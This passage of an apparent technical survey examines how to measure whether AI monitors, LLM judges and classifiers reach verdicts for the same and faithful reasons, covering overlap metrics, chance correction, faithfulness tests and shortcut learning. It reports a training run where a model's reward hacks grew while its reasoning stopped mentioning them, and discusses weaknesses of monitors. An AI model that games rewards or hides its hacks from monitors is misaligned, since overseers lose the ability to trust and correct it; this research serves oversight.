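Here G is the number of shared points, and Uₐ and U_b are the numbers of points that only one of the explanations makes. If the explanations share three points, and one has two unmatched points and the other has one, the result is 6 / (6 + 2 + 1) = 0.67. If o3's full list had contained five points, and three had matched the reviewer's four, its explanation would have scored 0.75 on recall and 0.67 on symmetric overlap.

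The gap is much larger for overseers that write long lists or vague points. The table shows three invented explanations, each compared with a reference of four points.

| Overseer's list | Recall, each point used once | Recall, a point may match several | F1, each point used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the four points and two others | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All four points and 46 others | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
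| One vague point that fits all four | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A monitor could get perfect recall by listing every fault it can think of. F1 penalizes this, but it also penalizes a monitor that finds a real fault the expert missed. Another remedy is to fix the list's length. In the evaluations for *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, every model had to give the same number of reasons, for example its top five. That tests whether a model can pick out the important points, but it also limits recall. If the reviewer made seven points, a model that gives five reasons can recall at most 5/7 of them, or about 0.71.

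The third row shows why each point may be matched only once. A remark such as "B follows the instructions better" arguably covers the missing name, the hashtags and the length. One-to-one matching gives credit for it only once. In that study, the matcher's instructions also ruled out credit for generic statements. Desai and colleagues' grouping protects less against such remarks, because one group can hold several points from each explanation. If their matcher put a vague point and four specific ones in a single group, the F1 would be 1.

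All these scores treat every point as equally important. If Monitor A and Monitor B both list the hard-coded total and the deleted log, they agree perfectly, even if A flagged the change because of the total and B because of the log. Desai and colleagues therefore calculate a second F1 only for the decisive factors. If Dₐ and D_b are the sets of factors that the two overseers call decisive,

Decisive F1 = 2 × (number of factors in both sets) / (size of Dₐ + size of D_b)

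For the monitors, this is 0. A further score, the interpretation score, is the share of matched groups in which the evidence points the same way, and for the same reason, in both explanations. It is lower when two monitors notice the deleted log but one reads it as concealment and the other as routine cleaning. The models that Desai and colleagues compared agreed less on what was decisive than on the evidence.

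For ordered lists, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also uses average precision, as a training signal. For each matching point in the list, this score takes the share of points up to and including it that match. It then divides the sum of these shares by the number of human points. Three matches among five reasons, against four human points, give (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75 if the matches come first and (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36 if they come last. Extra points at the end of the list don't lower the score, so it discourages padding only at the top.

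### Combining the reason with the verdict

The scores in *R-Align* combine reasons with verdicts. Its matcher first extracts from the reference the factors that decided the comparison, then checks whether the reward model's explanation names them explicitly. The answer is yes or no. An explanation fails if it is vague, invents a fault or misses the key error. *Spurious correctness* is the share of correct verdicts that fail this test, and the *fidelity score* is the share of all items on which both the verdict and the reason pass:

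spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a failing reason / correct verdicts

fidelity = correct verdicts with a passing reason / all items

It follows that

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

For example, the model Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 74.1% on one benchmark and a spurious correctness of 40.0%, so its fidelity was 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5%. Different combinations of accuracy and spurious correctness can give the same fidelity. An overseer with 90% accuracy and 40% spurious correctness has a fidelity of 54%, and so does one with 60% accuracy and 10% spurious correctness, although the first makes far fewer wrong decisions and the second can usually justify its correct ones.

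A reason can be true and still not match the reference. If a code change has two serious faults and the reference names only one, a monitor that names the other will count as spuriously correct. *R-Align* acknowledges the problem but argues that it matters little in practice, because strong models rarely fail the test. This argument would be more convincing if the references were independent of such models. On two of the three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference after seeing which reply had won. It was instructed to justify that result, citing tone or formatting if necessary. Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether reasons matched the references, and it had the lowest spurious correctness of all the models tested. A strong model may therefore pass because it justifies a given result as Gemini 3 Pro would.

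### Agreement by chance

None of these formulas has a term for chance, although some reasons fit almost any item. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studied whether models judge their own output consistently, and corrected the scores for chance with the formula for Cohen's kappa. The chance level in those tests is 1/2 for a yes-or-no question and 1/K for a choice among K options. Open-ended reasons have no fixed set of options, so their chance level must be estimated from the data. One way is to pair a reason that one overseer gave for one item with a reason that the other overseer gave for a different item, and run the same matcher on these mismatched pairs.

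Suppose two monitors both flag four code changes for the following reasons.

| Change | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard-coded result | Hard-coded result |
| 2 | Hard-coded result | Hard-coded result |
| 3 | Deleted test | Deleted test |
| 4 | Exposed password | Missing log |

The reasons match on three of the four changes, so the observed agreement is 0.75. Pairing each of Monitor A's reasons with Monitor B's reasons for the other three changes gives 12 pairs. Two of these match (A's reason for change 1 with B's for change 2, and A's for change 2 with B's for change 1), so chance agreement is 2/12 = 0.17. The kappa formula then gives an adjusted agreement of (0.75 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.70. If both monitors had written "hard-coded result" for all four changes, observed and chance agreement would both be 1 and the formula would be undefined. That is reasonable, because monitors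 that always give the same reason provide no evidence that they looked at the change.

The mismatched pairs should differ from the real ones only in the item. Most importantly, both reasons must support the same verdict. Reasons for flagging a change resemble each other more than they resemble reasons for passing one, so mixing verdicts would make chance agreement look too low. The lists should also be the usual length, and the items should be of the same kind, since a reason about a poem will rarely match one about a code change.

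Measuring agreement also requires choosing how specific the points should be. "The function returns 132.00 for the sample invoice" can't match a reason about any other change, whereas "the change hard-codes a result" can. Chance agreement is close to zero for very specific points, so correcting for it has almost no effect, but chance agreement can be substantial for broad categories such as the eight types of reasoning in *LiTEx*. The matcher has to apply the same level of detail to the real and the mismatched pairs. It also shouldn't see the item, or it may reject a mismatched reason just for mentioning the wrong file.

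A high adjusted score shows that the two overseers' reasons vary with the item in the same way, but those reasons can still be false. For example, if two monitors mistake the same tax rate for a hard-coded result, their reasons will agree on that change and not on mismatched pairs, so their shared mistake will still raise the adjusted score.

### Checking the matcher

Most of these studies use a language model as the matcher, so their results depend on its judgment. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compares two matchers, a relatively weak Qwen model and the stronger DeepSeek-R1. They gave the evaluated models almost identical Rationale Consistency scores, with an R² of 0.983 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship) and a typical difference of 0.006. The ranking of models also changed little on a second benchmark, which covered creative writing and used different human annotators (rank correlation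 0.85).

These results show that the choice between the two matchers hardly affects the scores, but they don't show that either matcher is correct. First, the scores are averages, so two matchers could each accept 40% of a model's points, and give it the same score, without accepting the same points. Second, the matchers may share a bias. If both accept vague remarks as matches and this adds 0.1 to every model's score, R² can still be 1 and the difference between the matchers' scores 0. The shared lure can affect matchers too, since two language models may well be lenient about the same things.

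Running the same matcher again gives no better assurance. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the self-consistency of ten models with how often they repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for their medical knowledge. The study was observational, and within a single model consistency didn't predict which topics produced mistakes, but it does show that consistency is not a substitute for correctness.

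Comparing a matcher with people is more informative, but the existing comparisons are small. For *R-Align*, people judged 53 explanations by Qwen3-14B that had led to the correct verdict, and Gemini 3 Pro's decisions reached an F1 of 0.90 against theirs. A matcher that accepted everything would have scored 0.75 if about 60% of the 53 passed, as on the full benchmark, and if F1 refers to passing explanations. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive for training, so the researchers replaced it with GPT-OSS-120B. They chose this model because it agreed best with Gemini (F1 between 0.84 and 0.91), so its link to human judgment was only indirect.

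Desai and colleagues took more precautions. Their matcher, Claude Opus 5.5, first grouped the points without being shown the verdicts, the direction of each point or the justifications. It was shown the directions and justifications only in a second step, when it compared interpretations. Showing it that two overseers agreed on the verdict might have biased it towards finding agreement in their reasons. Two people then checked its work, one on 32 documents and the other on 24. The researchers report Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement with the same formula as kappa but estimates that agreement differently. For yes-or-no questions, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" answers. This helps when nearly all the answers are "yes", because kappa can then be low even when people usually agree. If two people each approve 95 of 100 groups and never reject the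 same one, they agree on 90, but kappa is −0.05, while AC1 is 0.89.

The matcher's AC1 with the two people ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 on whether grouped points made the same point. But the people were checking groups that the matcher had already formed, which may have influenced them. They agreed with each other less (0.69) than either agreed with the matcher (0.93 and 0.82) on whether a point about ideas had rightly been left unmatched. The matcher, Opus 5.5, was also one of the models whose explanations were being compared. A stronger test would have people match the points without seeing the matcher's answer.

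### Broken reasoning behind a right answer

Matchers usually work on items where the overseer's verdict is correct, and there is evidence that a correct result makes models less critical of the reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested nine reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The researchers damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems but kept the answers valid. They did this by removing a premise from the problem, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step or replacing the argument with a circular one. The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the damage.

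All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, they noticed at least 97.4% of the time. When only the reasoning was wrong, GPT o1 noticed 25.2% of the time, GPT 5 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, 83.4%. Deleted steps were especially hard to notice. In a similar test with easier problems, 195 people solved 80.8% of the problems and detected 74.5% of the damaged solutions. They too were close to chance on deleted steps.

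The models often solved the problem themselves and then looked for their own answer in the solution. Some noticed something odd and explained it away. In one problem, a boy has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution gave the number of trucks as 20, justified only by invented principles. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation that it didn't contain. Sun and colleagues tested the cause directly in models whose internals they could access, by replacing the internal activity produced by the valid final answer with activity from an invalid one. A substantial share of the verdicts flipped.

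Mancoridis and Hitzig found a related weakness when models judged their own explanations. A model had to write a correct answer with a deliberately wrong reason, then say whether the result fitted that description. The average agreement, adjusted for chance, was 0.58. For a correct answer with an incomplete reason, it was −0.08, no better than chance. We can't tell from a low score which step failed, because the model may have written a better reason than it was asked for. But incomplete reasoning was the hardest case here, just as deleted steps were in Sun and colleagues' study.

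Comparing a reason with a reference is easier than checking a proof, because the matcher is given the point to look for. But it may credit an overseer with a point the overseer never made, as GPT 6 Astra did with the equation. Researchers can test for this error by giving the matcher correct verdicts with reasons they know are wrong. Mismatched pairs from the chance calculation are easy test cases, and near misses such as o3-mini's remark about the heading are harder ones.

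Once they know how often a matcher errs, they can correct the score. Let s be the share of true matches that the matcher accepts and f the share of non-matches that it wrongly accepts. Then

true agreement = (observed agreement − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the matcher labels 25% of pairs of reasons as matching, and it detects 90% of true matches (s = 0.9). If it wrongly matches 5% of the pairs that differ (f = 0.05), the true match rate is 24%. If it wrongly matches 20% of them (f = 0.20), the true rate is only 7%.

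## Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

Even a perfect matcher would compare only what two overseers wrote, not what made them decide. A stated reason is *faithful* to the extent that it is the operative reason, meaning the feature of the input that produced the verdict. Two overseers can write the same reason while responding to different features, or different reasons while responding to the same feature. Suppose both monitors have flagged the invoice change, which hard-codes a total and deletes a log.

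| | Same operative reason | Different operative reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Same stated reason** | Both write about the hard-coded total, and it triggered both flags. | Both write about the hard-coded total. It triggered Monitor A's flag, but the number of deleted lines triggered Monitor B's. |
| **Different stated reasons** | Monitor A writes about the total and Monitor B about the log. The number of deleted lines triggered both flags. | Monitor A writes about the total and Monitor B about the log, and each reason triggered that monitor's flag. |

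If a large deletion triggers both monitors and each then writes about a different fault, a single cause has produced what look like two separate findings. Both monitors will probably also flag a harmless change that deletes as many lines. Reason agreement can't reveal the shared cause, and it can be misleading even when faithfulness is fairly high. Suppose each monitor's stated reason is operative in 80% of the verdicts they share. Both reasons are then operative in 64% of those verdicts if the monitors' unfaithful explanations occur independently, and in anywhere from 60% to 80% if they don't.

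### Removing the cited feature

The most direct test of faithfulness is to edit the input to remove only the feature that the explanation cites, run the overseer again, and see whether the verdict changes. If Monitor A flagged the invoice change because of the hard-coded total, it should pass a version that calculates the total properly.

But the invoice change has a second fault, so one edit isn't enough. The table gives invented suspicion scores for four versions of the change, and any score above 50 counts as a flag.

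| Version of the change | Monitor A's score |
|---|---|
| Hard-coded total and deleted log | 82 |
| Hard-coded total only | 78 |
| Deleted log only | 35 |
| Neither | 10 |

Repairing the total lowers the score from 82 to 35 and removes the flag, while restoring the log lowers it only to 78. An explanation that cites the total is therefore faithful. If repairing the total had lowered the score only to 60, Monitor A would still have flagged the change because of the deleted log, even though the faulty total was also enough for a flag by itself. So an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that a reason is unfaithful, and researchers need versions that contain each feature alone.

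When the stated reason is an omission, such as the missing warning in the medical answer described earlier, researchers add what is missing. To test the reason for a passing verdict, they insert the fault that the overseer claims to have ruled out.

An edit can also change the verdict for reasons unrelated to the cited feature, for instance by making the input shorter or less natural. A control edit of similar size, to a part the explanation doesn't mention, shows how large this effect is. Some overseers also change their verdicts when they see the same input twice. If this happens on 10% of items, and removing the cited feature changes the verdict on 40%, the removal accounts for about 30 of the 40 percentage points.

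### Predicting verdicts from the explanation

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict the overseer's verdicts on other inputs. To test this, researchers show one group of readers an input and its verdict, and show a second group the explanation as well. Both groups then predict the overseer's verdicts on altered versions of the input. If the first group is right 70% of the time and the second 85%, the explanation adds 15 percentage points to accuracy. The first group is necessary because readers can guess many verdicts without the explanation, from their own idea of what counts as a fault.

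The altered versions have to separate features that usually occur together. For example, changes that delete a log usually delete many lines, so an explanation that cites the log would predict most verdicts correctly even if the number of lines were the actual reason. Testing one version that deletes a one-line log and another that deletes a long but useless comment would show which feature affects the verdict. A vague explanation such as "the change looks suspicious" fails this test because it doesn't help the reader predict the verdict on either version.

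### Changing a cue that should not matter

Researchers can also change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the order of two replies. Suppose a judge prefers reply A when A comes first and praises its brevity, then prefers reply B when B comes first and praises its detail. The texts are the same in both runs, so the order decided the verdict and neither explanation is faithful. If the judge had written that it preferred whichever reply came first, its explanation would have been faithful even though its verdict was biased.

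Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, applied this kind of test to LLM judges of summaries. They use the term *rationalization bias* for the systematic production of plausible but unfaithful explanations. Since nobody can control every feature that might affect a verdict, they tested a narrower property, *cue invariance*. Let X be the texts, C an irrelevant cue such as a label, r the judge's ranking and e its explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if

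P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

where φ is any measurable property of the explanation and E is its average. In other words, changing the cue while keeping the texts fixed should change neither the rankings nor, on average, the explanations.

The researchers collected 1,000 summaries of documents on subjects such as business, literature and science. Most of their experiments used pairs of paraphrases that one LLM had written to have the same meaning, so neither summary deserved to win. They varied the labels, which attributed a summary to an LLM or to older software that extracts sentences. Judges saw no labels, labels designated as true, the same labels swapped, or credible but uninformative badges. In another condition, judges chose with swapped labels and then saw the labels corrected.

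Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters acted as judges under three protocols. In the baseline, the judge gave a verdict with a brief explanation. In the second protocol, it assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, it had to write notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts. It could not edit these notes afterwards, and had to base its scores and ranking on them alone.

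The main measure of how labels affected verdicts is the share of all movement that went toward the summary the label favoured:

label anchoring = movement toward the favoured verdict / (movement toward the favoured verdict + movement toward the opposite verdict + movement toward a tie)

Each movement is the increase in that verdict's frequency compared with the unlabelled condition, and decreases count as 0. Under true labels, every baseline judge scored 1.00 and Proof-Before-Preference judges scored between 0 and 0.77. A score of 1.00 describes only the direction of the movement, so a judge would get it whether the favoured verdict rose from 45% to 47% or from 45% to 85% at the expense of the opposite one.

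Swapped labels gave baseline scores near 0. If judges had been following the labels, swapping them should have moved verdicts the other way. The results fit better with labels of any kind moving verdicts toward the same summary. Correcting the swapped labels changed 76–85% of baseline verdicts, but at most about half of the verdicts could have moved in the direction of the correction, because unlabelled verdicts had split almost evenly and the swapped labels had hardly increased the verdicts they favoured. Some judges probably changed their verdict just because they were asked again. Under Proof-Before-Preference, only 5–22% of verdicts changed.

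Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone, without changing its content. The table shows the padding results as ranges across the five judges. Distance measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. The last column gives the share of explanations that matched the cue, for instance by treating the padding as useful detail.

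| Protocol | Shift toward the padded summary | Distance between explanations | Explanations matching the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4–11 points | 0.14–0.18 | 30–55% |
| Criteria before verdict | 9–14 points | 0.22–0.28 | 48–70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0–2 points | 0.08–0.11 | 15–26% |

A confident tone had similar effects. Assessing criteria before the verdict made judges more susceptible to both padding and a confident tone, even though one of the criteria was conciseness, which should have counted against padding. Requiring a judge to reason first therefore does not guarantee that it will reason from the right features. The explanations also matched the cue much more often than the cue changed a verdict. Some judges would presumably have praised detail anyway, but the gap suggests that an irrelevant cue can affect agreement on reasons while barely affecting agreement on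 verdicts.

Proof-Before-Preference judges may seem robust partly because they rated 82–94% of unlabelled pairs as ties. That can't be the whole explanation, since judges who assessed criteria first also rated 71–84% of the pairs as ties and were the most susceptible. The locked notes don't ensure faithfulness, because a judge can still choose what to note with a preferred winner in mind.

Tapwal and colleagues report a result that is hard to interpret, a distance of 0.75–0.81 between explanations written with and without labels when the verdict stayed the same. They define distance as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. These distances would require cosines between −0.50 and −0.62, which are very unlikely for two explanations about the same summaries. The figures may instead be another measure defined in the paper, the share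 of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. The study gives no confidence intervals and covers only small models and one task. Tapwal and colleagues describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation, so a judge that passes these tests may still respond to some other irrelevant cue.

### How much of a verdict the rubric scores explain

Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria to score before giving an overall verdict. The scores are a stated reason in numerical form, and researchers can check whether the verdict follows from them without having to edit any inputs. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) ran this check on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. On this benchmark, a judge compares each model's replies with those of a reference model. Four judges scored the comparisons on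 correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the overall score o from the five criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + error

The β values are the weights that best fit the judge's verdicts. A second version of the formula added squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the judge combined criteria in a more complicated way. R² is the share of the variation in overall scores that each version accounts for. The researchers used the higher R² as the judge's *schematic adherence*.

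| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These models are old, and newer judges may follow their rubrics more closely. Some of the unexplained variation can also arise even when judges follow their scores, because the prompt told them to consider how much each criterion should count in the domain at hand, but the formula uses one set of weights for every query. Suppose a judge decides purely on correctness for half the queries and purely on style for the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated and vary equally, the linear formula explains only 50% of the variation, even though the judge follows its scores exactly.

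Another result in the paper makes that explanation less convincing. Averaged across judges, the scores for most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. If two criteria correlated at 0.93 across individual verdicts, switching between them would hardly matter, and the same judge would have only 3.5% unexplained variation. The innocent explanation therefore works only if scores for individual replies correlate much less strongly. Failed attempts to extract a judge's answer, which counted as "no preference", may account for some of the remaining variation.

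A low R² is evidence that a rubric doesn't account for the verdicts, but a high R² wouldn't prove that the scores produced them. A judge could choose a winner first and then give it higher marks on everything. The verdict would then be easy to predict from the scores, and the criteria would correlate strongly, as they did here. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring the criteria separately rather than together changed the scores considerably but preserved the ranking of the models. So a judge's mark for correctness depends partly on which other criteria are in the prompt.

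After the researchers converted the verdicts into overall rankings of models, the same formula explained 99.8% of the variation. Someone who checked only the rankings would miss the problem and conclude that the judges followed the rubric almost perfectly.

### Written reasoning under training pressure

Reasoning written before a verdict can be part of its cause, while an explanation written afterward can at most report the cause. This allows further tests of reasoning written beforehand. Tapwal and colleagues mention work by Lanham and colleagues that includes an early-answer test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the remaining sentences probably didn't affect it. Tapwal and colleagues also mention FaithLM, a method that tests explanations against contrary ones.

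Faithfulness can also change during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, separate from any production model, in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. The analysis covered reward hacks, solutions that score well by exploiting the grader. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

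If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its hacks could have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

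The model in this run was doing tasks rather than judging them, but the same pressure could affect an overseer's reasons if its developers reward it for writing approved ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

### True reasons that did not produce the verdict

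One reply to this evidence is that a reason can be unfaithful and still be true. Suppose the number of deleted lines triggered Monitor B's flag, and Monitor B then looked for a fault to cite and found the deleted log. A reviewer can open the change, confirm that the log is gone and that it held the only record of the failure, and reject the change. What triggered the flag makes no difference, just as a mathematical proof is valid whatever led its author to believe the theorem. On this view, overseers should give reasons that people can check, and faithfulness matters much less. Proof-Before-Preference would be useful for its quotations alone, because a reader can look them up.

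The reply is right about individual "fault" verdicts, since one real and sufficiently serious fault justifies a flag. The fault must be serious because an overseer that looks for a reason after deciding can often find a true but minor complaint. In the earlier constructed cases, a change with one flag had a 0.471 chance of being bad. Suppose the monitor can find a true complaint about every bad change it flags and about 40% of the good changes it flags. Confirming the complaint then raises the chance only to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.4 × 0.09) = 0.69. If the reviewer accepts only faults that would justify rejection by themselves, confirming the stated reason also confirms the verdict.

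The same defence is much weaker for passes and preferences, because no single true reason can justify them. A judge that prefers a reply because it is longer can list three of the reply's real strengths and leave out a serious error. The reader can check each listed strength, but would have to examine both replies in full to know whether the verdict is right.

A true reason also does not show how the overseer will behave on the next item. If Monitor B flags changes because of how many lines they delete, it will miss a change that deletes only a one-line log, however accurate its past explanations were. Two unfaithful monitors may give different true reasons for flags that have the same cause, so a reviewer can trust both reasons without treating the flags as independent.

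This defence is weakest for reward models. If a generative reward model prefers longer replies but always justifies its choice with true remarks about accuracy, a model trained on its preferences will still learn to write longer replies. Training usually uses the preference and discards the explanation, so the reason that produced the preference shapes the trained model even if nobody finds anything false in the stated reason.

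## Classifiers that reach the right label through a shortcut

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, usually returns a label with no explanation, so it can use the wrong reason without stating anything false. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right label in the training data but isn't what makes the label right. Researchers often call a model that relies on one a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to have learned to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing the face.

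### How a model learns a shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct labels. Suppose developers train one on code changes, half of which are bad because they hard-code a result. In this dataset, the bad changes also tend to delete many lines. The classifier can learn to recognize hard-coding, with a few mistakes, or to count deleted lines, and either method gives the right label 98% of the time. If it gives its chosen label a probability of 0.98, the average loss is the same for both:

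−(0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02) = 0.098

The loss therefore can't steer training towards the real fault, and the model tends to learn whichever feature is easier to detect. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) demonstrated this with images of 5 × 5 pixels. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image, but the network learned the corner rule in every training run. The corner rule may have been easier to learn because the images used four colours, which allow only four ways for the corners to match but 24 ways for the three pixels to differ.

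Now compare a fault classifier, which recognizes hard-coding, with a deletion classifier, which counts lines. The table assumes that they make their mistakes independently.

| Data | Fault classifier's accuracy | Deletion classifier's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data like the training data | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| New data, deletions unrelated to faults | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| New data, good changes usually delete more | 98% | 2% | 4% |

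On the ordinary test data, Cohen's kappa is 0.92, but this high agreement follows from the classifiers' high accuracy and is no evidence that they share a reason. When there are two labels and each classifier is wrong on 2% of items, they can't disagree on more than 4%, whatever features they use.

A classifier that has learned to detect the real fault could still lower its loss by also using the shortcut. Combining the two features would let it be more confident when they agree and less confident when they don't, which would cut the loss from 0.098 to 0.031.

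### Source tags in horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both recognized horses accurately. To find out how, the researchers divided each output f(x) among the pixels of the image:

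R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here R₁ is the share assigned to the first pixel, and so on for all d pixels. Displaying these shares over the photograph produces a heat map, also called an attribution or saliency map. This map is the closest substitute for a stated reason when a classifier produces no text, but it shows only where the evidence was, like the highlighted words in ERASER.

The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

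The network also used a shortcut, recognizing some aeroplanes by the padding at the image borders, which was usually plain blue. The researchers found this by grouping its heat maps automatically, after missing it when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye. The same method showed that the Fisher vector classifier recognized horses in several ways, including by the tag, the horse and rider, and the hurdles used in riding. A single classifier can therefore give the same label for different reasons on different images.

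### Shared words in language inference

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that natural language inference models labelled a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appeared in the premise. This shortcut gives the right label for "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor", but the wrong one for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". In the standard training set, MNLI, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. A model could account for 133 of the contradicting examples with another crude rule, about negation.

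Their test, HANS, has 30,000 examples that cover this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rules give the right answer in half of the examples and the wrong answer in the other half. All four models tested, including BERT, which was among the best at the time, were almost always right on the first half. On the second half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would have given 50%. Crowd workers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both halves, so their mistakes probably didn't come from following these rules.

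The researchers then retrained the models with 30,000 similar examples, about 8% of the size of the original training set. This largely fixed the failures on HANS, but BERT's accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that test could hardly distinguish a model that used the shortcut from one that didn't. When the researchers withheld some sentence types from the added examples, BERT sometimes learned a new shortcut, such as labeling every example with a passive premise as non-entailment.

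### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

In medical imaging, a shortcut can carry information about the diagnosis. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

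| Test data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

All four scores come from one network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data. Its combined score is higher than its score at either hospital because many of the combined comparisons pair a Mount Sinai X-ray with an NIH one. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have scored 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, so this network could have used the hospital as a cue. It scored no lower at Indiana than within either training hospital, so the drop from 0.931 probably reflects the loss of that cue more than a poorer reading of the lungs.

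Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how common pneumonia was in each hospital's training X-rays while keeping the overall rate fixed. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the classifier scored higher on new X-rays from those hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise.

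COVID-19 datasets made the problem worse because they commonly took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models on data built this way. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. In one test, swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches had a larger effect.

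Testing at a new hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays in both of their datasets, so a model that relied on positioning would have kept some of its apparent skill. Checks for particular shortcuts are also limited, because a dataset that passes one may still contain other shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast, and found them in one COVID-19 dataset but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

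### Equally accurate models that diverge

Two models with the same design and training data can still rely on different features. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a model's initial weights, then determine which model the developers get. In the hospital example, by contrast, the shortcut improved the test score, so training for that score favored using it.

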